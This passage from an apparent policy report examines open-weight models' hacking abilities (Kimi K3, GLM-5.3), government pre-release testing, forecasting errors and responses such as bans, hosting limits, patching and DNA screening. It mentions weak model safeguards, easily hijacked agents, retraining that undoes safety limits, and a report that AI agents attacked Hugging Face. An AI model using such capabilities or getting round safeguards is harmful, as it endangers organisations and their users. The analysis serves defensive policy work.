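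A month is too short to settle the argument. If evidence takes about eight months to appear, as it did for the LAMEHUG malware, the first good evidence on GLM-5.3 will come in the spring of 2027. A quiet autumn could also mean that giving defenders a head start worked. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If defenders fixed the flaws that attackers would have used, an accurate warning would look exaggerated. Lambert's case is strongest against people who predicted immediate disaster and much weaker against those who said that defenders needed a head start.

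### A trend that missed the next model

Test scores from successive open-weight releases should give warning of what later ones can do, without comparison to closed models. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench scores rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 32% for Kimi K3, which was released a month later. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach about 40% in mid-August.

On 14 August Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4%. The figure is the company's own, but its figure for GLM-5.2 had agreed with the two governments' result. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the new model and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The institute published its results on 30 October, about two months after the weights came out, so they confirmed the increase too late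 to serve as a warning.

Officials who counted only full exploits would have had even less warning, because that count stayed at zero until GLM-5.3's weights came out, about five weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. A score with partial credit is a better indicator because it can rise before the first full exploit, but it still didn't correctly predict the size of this jump.

The cause of the jump would have been hard to see from outside. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and got its gains from further training on longer and more varied tasks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, while its score on Agents' Last Exam rose only from 23.8 to 28.5. An official watching for larger models would have missed the change.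 Pilz, Heim and Brown link ability to computing power, and further training does use some, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Closed models are no easier to predict. UK AISI tracks a cyber "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend too.

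UK AISI made a similar mistake about Zero Energy, the cyber range it spent five months building. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, once for about $50. Predictions about the next closed model have been poor even when forecasters had the best data. A warning based on an existing closed model is more dependable, but it gives no more notice than the time open-weight models take to catch up.

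### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on Thursday 16 July and planned to publish the weights by Monday 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI had a week to test the model and published their assessment on Thursday 23 July, which left everyone else one full working day before the weights were due.

A week was enough to run ExploitBench and The Last Ones but not UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks, which the institute had always planned to run after the weights came out. The few days after the assessment had some practical value. A hosting company that planned to offer Kimi K3 could learn that the model's own safeguards were weak and that the company would need to add a filter. A security team could learn that the model might break into a weakly defended network, but could do little about it over a weekend.

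The assessment does not seem to have changed the release. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published the weights together with tools for running AI agents at scale. Two governments had found the model much weaker at hacking than the leading American ones, so Moonshot had little reason to hesitate, and neither office could have delayed the release.

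The assessment was probably most useful as a correction to the news. Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day thezvi describes, and he criticises an Axios article for concluding from one popular ranking that America had lost its lead in AI. Few people had been able to try the model by then. For a politician deciding how worried to be, a limited government test was better evidence than a ranking and a fall in share prices.

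Two later Chinese releases followed the same pattern.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | Days between | First US or UK government test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 11 | 23 July, before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | 14 | 17 September, about 20 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 | None apparently published |

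Z.ai deliberately delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia has worked with Z.ai on safety, so it is not neutral. The delay was a better opportunity for government testing than the one before Kimi K3's weights were released, because it was longer and the model was more dangerous, but neither the US nor the UK office published a result in time.

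They may have tested the model privately during those two weeks, though such a test would also have been harder to interpret. If the request screening that CNA reported had blocked some of the testers' requests, the service would have looked less capable than the weights released afterward. Kimi K3's weak safeguards made its test results easier to apply to the released weights.

Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers give a standards body up to 30 days to review a model before release. That is almost three times as long as UK AISI, CAISI and the public together had before Kimi K3's weights were due. The scheme would at first be voluntary for leading developers, and Chinese companies might not join. A developer can also publish the weights on the first day, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, which leaves no time for review before release.

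### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

A forecast based on the lag fails if the lag changes, and distillation could shorten it. In distillation, a developer sends a closed model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, which avoids much of the trial and error that went into the original. The developer needs access to the closed model first, so a company that restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes its model harder to copy.

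Thezvi thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude, probably mostly Fable, but that this comes nowhere near fully explaining its performance. The Decoder had linked the model's weakness at hacking to distillation, which is training on another model's answers, and it sees the model's weakness at mathematics as a further sign of this. Anthropic's filters do not block mathematics, so they could explain only the hacking result. If distillation caused both weaknesses, a more likely reason is that a model trained this way learns to imitate answers better than it learns to solve new problems.

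If filters kept distilled models from learning to hack, open-weight models should trail closed ones by more in hacking than in other fields. But in CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than it did overall. Filters may also let through more than their designers intend, since in chemistry experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, an open-weight model improved by training on a protected model's answers. A developer can also let a model practise hacking, as Z.ai did, which requires no answers from a closed model.

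Limits on computing power could lengthen the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any open-weight model before it. thezvi attributes many of its gains to size and expects it will be a while before Moonshot can increase size that much again. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many, and by the company's own figures, it easily beat Kimi K3 at building exploits. A shortage of processors might therefore delay progress in general ability more than in hacking.

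Developers could also stop publishing their best weights, or weaken models before release, as Moonshot and Tencent did with the hacking abilities of their autumn releases. In either case, a forecast based on the past lag would predict too early a date. But the lag depends on whichever capable developer publishes first, so it will lengthen only if all of them hold back.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, Help Net Security reports. He based this on a lag of four to six months, slightly narrower than the range UK AISI published in July. Counted from the Zero Energy results of 1 December, that lag would end between April and June. Haigh's forecast covers the whole year, so it would hold even if the lag doubled. This makes it more likely to be right but less useful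 to defenders. To check it, UK AISI would have to run new open-weight models on Zero Energy and report how many runs succeed, since Astra never failed.

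## What can a government do when a released model proves dangerous?

A government can't take back a published model, but it can keep the model out of its own systems, make it harder for other people to get, and help likely victims defend themselves and recover. The best measure depends on who is in danger. CAISI found that attackers could easily hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models, which mainly endangers the people who use those agents. A warning or a ban can protect these users, because most will follow it. GLM-5.3's ability to build browser exploits endangers other people, and criminals who want that ability will ignore a warning or a ban.

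### Why recall fails

Suppose the US government decided to recall GLM-5.3. Because Z.ai is a Chinese company, the government couldn't order it to close its download page. The government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files.

Other users would already have uploaded their own copies. Hugging Face could find the identical ones by comparing hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would miss every copy that someone had compressed, retrained or merged with another model.

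The files would also remain in other places, such as Alibaba's ModelScope platform in China. People can share weights by torrent, where users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to close. Hosting companies have copies too. Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer open weights to its customers. Only American hosts would have to obey an American order.

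Private copies are the hardest to remove. With each weight rounded to four bits, GLM-5.3 takes up about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive, and nobody keeps a register of who has a copy. Even near-total cooperation would probably leave some copies, and anyone with one could upload it again. If 1,000 people had copies and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that every copy would be deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

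Some copies of a released model are built into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment. The models can be harder to find, because a company may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed Chinese model.

No government appears to have persuaded a developer to withdraw published weights. The nearest case is probably Google's Gemma. In late 2025 Google removed this open-weight model from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a criminal accusation against her. The weights stayed available for download. In April 2024 Microsoft voluntarily took down the weights of WizardLM-2 within about a day of publishing them, because its researchers had missed a required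 toxicity test. But people who had already downloaded the model put it back on Hugging Face.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a society can do once an AI ability has spread too widely for anyone to control at the source. It traces how harmful use leads to initial harm and then to wider damage. A society can avoid the harmful use, defend itself so that the use does no harm, or remedy the damage.

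A criminal might want to use GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital. The threat of prison might put him off, or he might fail to find the weights (avoid). If he goes ahead, the hospital may already have fixed the flaw he needs (defend). If he gets in and locks the patient records, the hospital can restore them from a backup (remedy). The fix and the backup work whichever model he uses, so the hospital doesn't have to start again when a new model comes out.

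Most of the measures that governments have discussed for Chinese models come under "avoid", and they differ in what they block.

### Blocking the app and restricting the weights

By early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. The governments were mainly concerned about data, since DeepSeek's privacy policy says it stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Blocking the app solves that problem by stopping phones from sending data to DeepSeek.

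Banning a model's app or website does nothing about its weights. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok, partly because criminals were using the model to write malicious software. But those criminals could run a private copy, and a law about apps and websites probably doesn't cover a file of weights.

| Measure | The developer's own app | A copy at an American hosting company | A private copy |
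|---|---|---|---|
| Block the app on government devices | Stops officials using it | No effect | No effect |
| Ban the model from government systems | Stops officials using it | Stops officials using it | Stops officials using it, if inspectors recognise a renamed copy |
| Remove the weights from American download sites | No effect | The copy keeps running | The copy keeps running, and new ones are less convenient to get |
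| Forbid American companies to host the model | No effect | Ends the service | No effect |

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have used DeepSeek's own service or a private copy of the model, and blocking the DeepSeek app on officials' phones would not have prevented either.

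### Warnings and purchasing rules

Issuing a warning takes little effort and can influence businesses that care about their reputation or their customers' data. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a think-tank study that recommends that the US government publish security assessments of advanced Chinese systems and issue more detailed cyber alerts about them. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a stronger measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. Airbnb, one of the companies the rule would affect, says it runs only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers.

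Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Cursor, whose coding model is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had bought Cursor in August, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch. Warnings also have no effect on criminals or on companies that don't know which model is in the software they buy.

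Governments have more control over what they use themselves. An order that became public in October bars DeepSeek from US federal civilian agencies' systems. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to work on federal contracts, and to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models.

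CAISI can test models before agencies buy them. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support pre-purchase evaluation for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. This is one of the few places where a CAISI test could directly determine whether someone gets a model. The agreement covers agencies that use USAi, but it could miss an agency that downloads a free model or a contractor that builds one into a website. In September Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology. No results from the GSA agreement appear to be public, so there is no evidence yet that it has kept a risky model out.

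### Limits on platforms and clouds

Removing a model from Hugging Face would affect people who download whatever is easiest to find. It might stop someone from misusing the model on impulse, but no government seems to have tried it with a leading model, so nobody knows how many people it would deter.

Limits on hosting could do more, because the largest models need expensive machines. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Few companies could honestly guarantee a model's security, so the order might have worked as a ban.

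The effect of a hosting ban would depend on the model's size, because larger models are harder for users to run themselves. Kimi K3 needs about ten Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold its weights when they are rounded to four bits. GLM-5.3 needs two. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits, so a ban would be more effective against the less dangerous model. Foreign hosts could also keep serving both.

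Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List may not stop Americans from getting its models. The department considered listing Chinese developers, which Axios describes as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and American researchers still got the weights. The list mainly limits what American companies can supply to a foreign one, so it may slow the developer's next model more than it slows the spread of the current one.

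### Influencing the next release

A government can also ask a developer to change its next model or delay publishing the weights. American developers with CAISI agreements have a channel for this, but there is no sign that CAISI or UK AISI got Moonshot to change Kimi K3.

The Chinese government seems to have had more success. Ding and Anderson report that after it proposed its export ban, Moonshot and Tencent made their autumn models worse at hacking, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft ban could also restrict the overseas use of any language model that officials consider "world-leading". The companies may have had other reasons for these changes, such as selling access to their best models, and the changes don't affect weights that are already public. Attackers might also be able to undo Moonshot and Tencent's changes through further training,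 which nearly doubled an older Qwen model's score on a hacking benchmark.

### Patching and early access for defenders

Defensive measures can protect people even from an attacker who already has the weights. The most basic is patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws. Google has fixed the flaws in ExploitBench, so a fully updated Chrome browser is not vulnerable to any of the exploits that models build for the benchmark. A high score therefore mostly indicates danger to people who update late.

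Organisations have less and less time to install security fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days. In Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash needed eight hours to turn two known flaws into one exploit. Cyber Essentials, the British government's certification scheme for basic security, gives organisations 14 days to install important updates. A company that waited until the last day would be exposed for more than 13 days to an attacker who worked as fast as the model did.

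Some machines can't be patched quickly, or at all, because their makers no longer publish updates. A hospital with an old scanner can isolate it from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach patient records. Patching also fails against flaws that only the attacker knows about, and Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find some previously unknown flaws.

Giving defenders early access to the strongest closed models lets them look for flaws that open-weight models will be able to find several months later. But somebody still has to fix those flaws. Defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and fixing them all before GLM-5.3 came out would have taken about 70 fixes a day. Each fix protects only the people who install it. Small companies are unlikely to get early access, so they depend on these fixes.

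The White House wants its own arrangements to include such access. Its framework for reviewing advanced models is supposed to name the "trusted partners" who will get them early, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August it was unclear whether these partners would include any foreign government. This matters to Britain because its defenders rely on much of the same software. Open-weight developers can also warn defenders, as Z.ai did when it told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3.

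Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A defender who runs the weights privately can have the model analyse stolen passwords or attack code without sending them to another company, and no provider's filter will block the request. A ban would take this tool away from law-abiding defenders without stopping attackers who ignore the law from using it.

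### Advice from the NCSC

UK AISI's July study of open-weight models mentions NCSC advice to invest in baseline security and to use AI for defence. The baseline consists largely of familiar measures, such as the firewalls, secure settings, updates, access controls and malware protection covered by Cyber Essentials.

These measures suit the attacks that testers have seen open-weight models carry out. In its one complete run of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 started with access to the network. A company that keeps intruders out with good login security, such as requiring a code as well as a password, would block the attack before the stage that UK AISI tested. Nobody was watching alarms on the simulated network, so a real company that watches its alarms might also catch the model during one of its many failed attempts.

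The British government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. The advice is also voluntary and reaches organisations with staff who have time to follow it. A ten-person business with no IT department may never read it.

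### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The same approach can work in biology, where someone with a model's instructions still needs materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks can stop a buyer whichever model they used, and officials don't need to know whether the model's answers were correct.

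Screening also has to keep up with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their DNA sequences looked unfamiliar. Many of the new sequences got past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they couldn't determine how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous.

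A US framework from 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. President Trump ordered a revision in 2025, and his AI Action Plan supports a similar requirement. Such a rule covers universities but not private buyers without federal money, and British screening guidance is voluntary. Screening also can't stop someone who has their own DNA synthesiser or who wants to make a chemical weapon.

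### Repairing the damage

Remedies get less attention than bans, although some attacks will succeed whatever governments do. A backup that is disconnected from the network lets a company restore data that an attacker has locked or deleted. It can't undo theft, which is how The Last Ones ends. After a theft, a bank has to change passwords, warn customers, watch for fraud and compensate people who lose money. It can also tell other banks how the attacker got in. In South Korea, where the break-ins took place within days of each other, a fast warning from the first victim could have helped other banks protect themselves.

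One of the House committees' five groups of recommendations covers sharing information about threats and strengthening defences. These measures would help against an attacker using any model, American or Chinese, while much of the rest concerns Chinese models specifically.

### What London and Washington did in 2026

The UK responded to the findings on GLM-5.2 with advice. UK AISI said that defenders had a short window to prepare and that its results reinforced what the NCSC was already telling organisations. It did not propose restricting GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and said that no current approach to managing open-weight models guarantees safety.

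The reaction to Kimi K3 was much stronger in Washington, but it had little to do with the test results. On 23 July, the day UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that an official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Both accusations concern how Moonshot built Kimi K3, not the capabilities that the assessment covered.

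Senior officials then debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pushed for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says the administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Even the cloud ban might not have restricted the weights, since a company can host public weights without doing business with Moonshot.

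The White House framework that was due in August does not apply to released weights. It comes from the executive order of 2 June and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Developers who take part give the government 30 days to review a model before launch and limit their own employees' access during that time.

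Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models. The extension would give the government a chance to act before a participating developer published its weights. It would do nothing about GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret in September, so the public knows its terms only from people who have seen it or heard officials describe it.

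Hindustan Times reported that by mid-November the administration had taken no punitive action against the Chinese developers. It had done more about future models. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely through data centres abroad.

The October order on federal systems names DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on UK AISI's simulated network. Naming DeepSeek makes sense if the purpose is to protect agencies' data or keep easily hijacked agents out of their systems, but if the order is meant as a response to the 2026 findings on hacking, it names the wrong developer.

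### The dispute over bans

The chairmen of the two House committees think the government has already waited too long. They point out that the House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. In their view, a government that can test models but can't act on the results can only describe a problem while it grows. The Huawei history supports their case for controlling what agencies and power companies use. It is less useful for deciding what to do about attackers. Replacing Huawei's equipment removed the risk from American networks, but criminals would still have their copies of GLM-5.3 even if every American company replaced it.

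Opponents of a ban emphasize that difference. Semafor considers enforcement futile and wants people to prepare for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without safeguards. A group of 179 startups told the administration that blocking foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. The startups have an interest in cheap models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have in fewer competitors. The opponents' argument is strong against a general ban, but a rule for government systems can be worthwhile without stopping every criminal. An agency is safer if it keeps an easily hijacked AI agent away from its email, even if everyone else keeps using that agent.

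Others would use test results to decide what developers may publish next. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, American laboratories would publish weights only after an independent risk evaluation. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid leaving the field to China. A good American model could attract businesses that now use Kimi or Qwen, but a hacker would still choose whichever model was most useful for an attack.

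Such a rule would also need a standard for what is too dangerous to publish. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. Capability is the better basis for deciding on release, because a model six months behind can still be used to break into a hospital's computer network.
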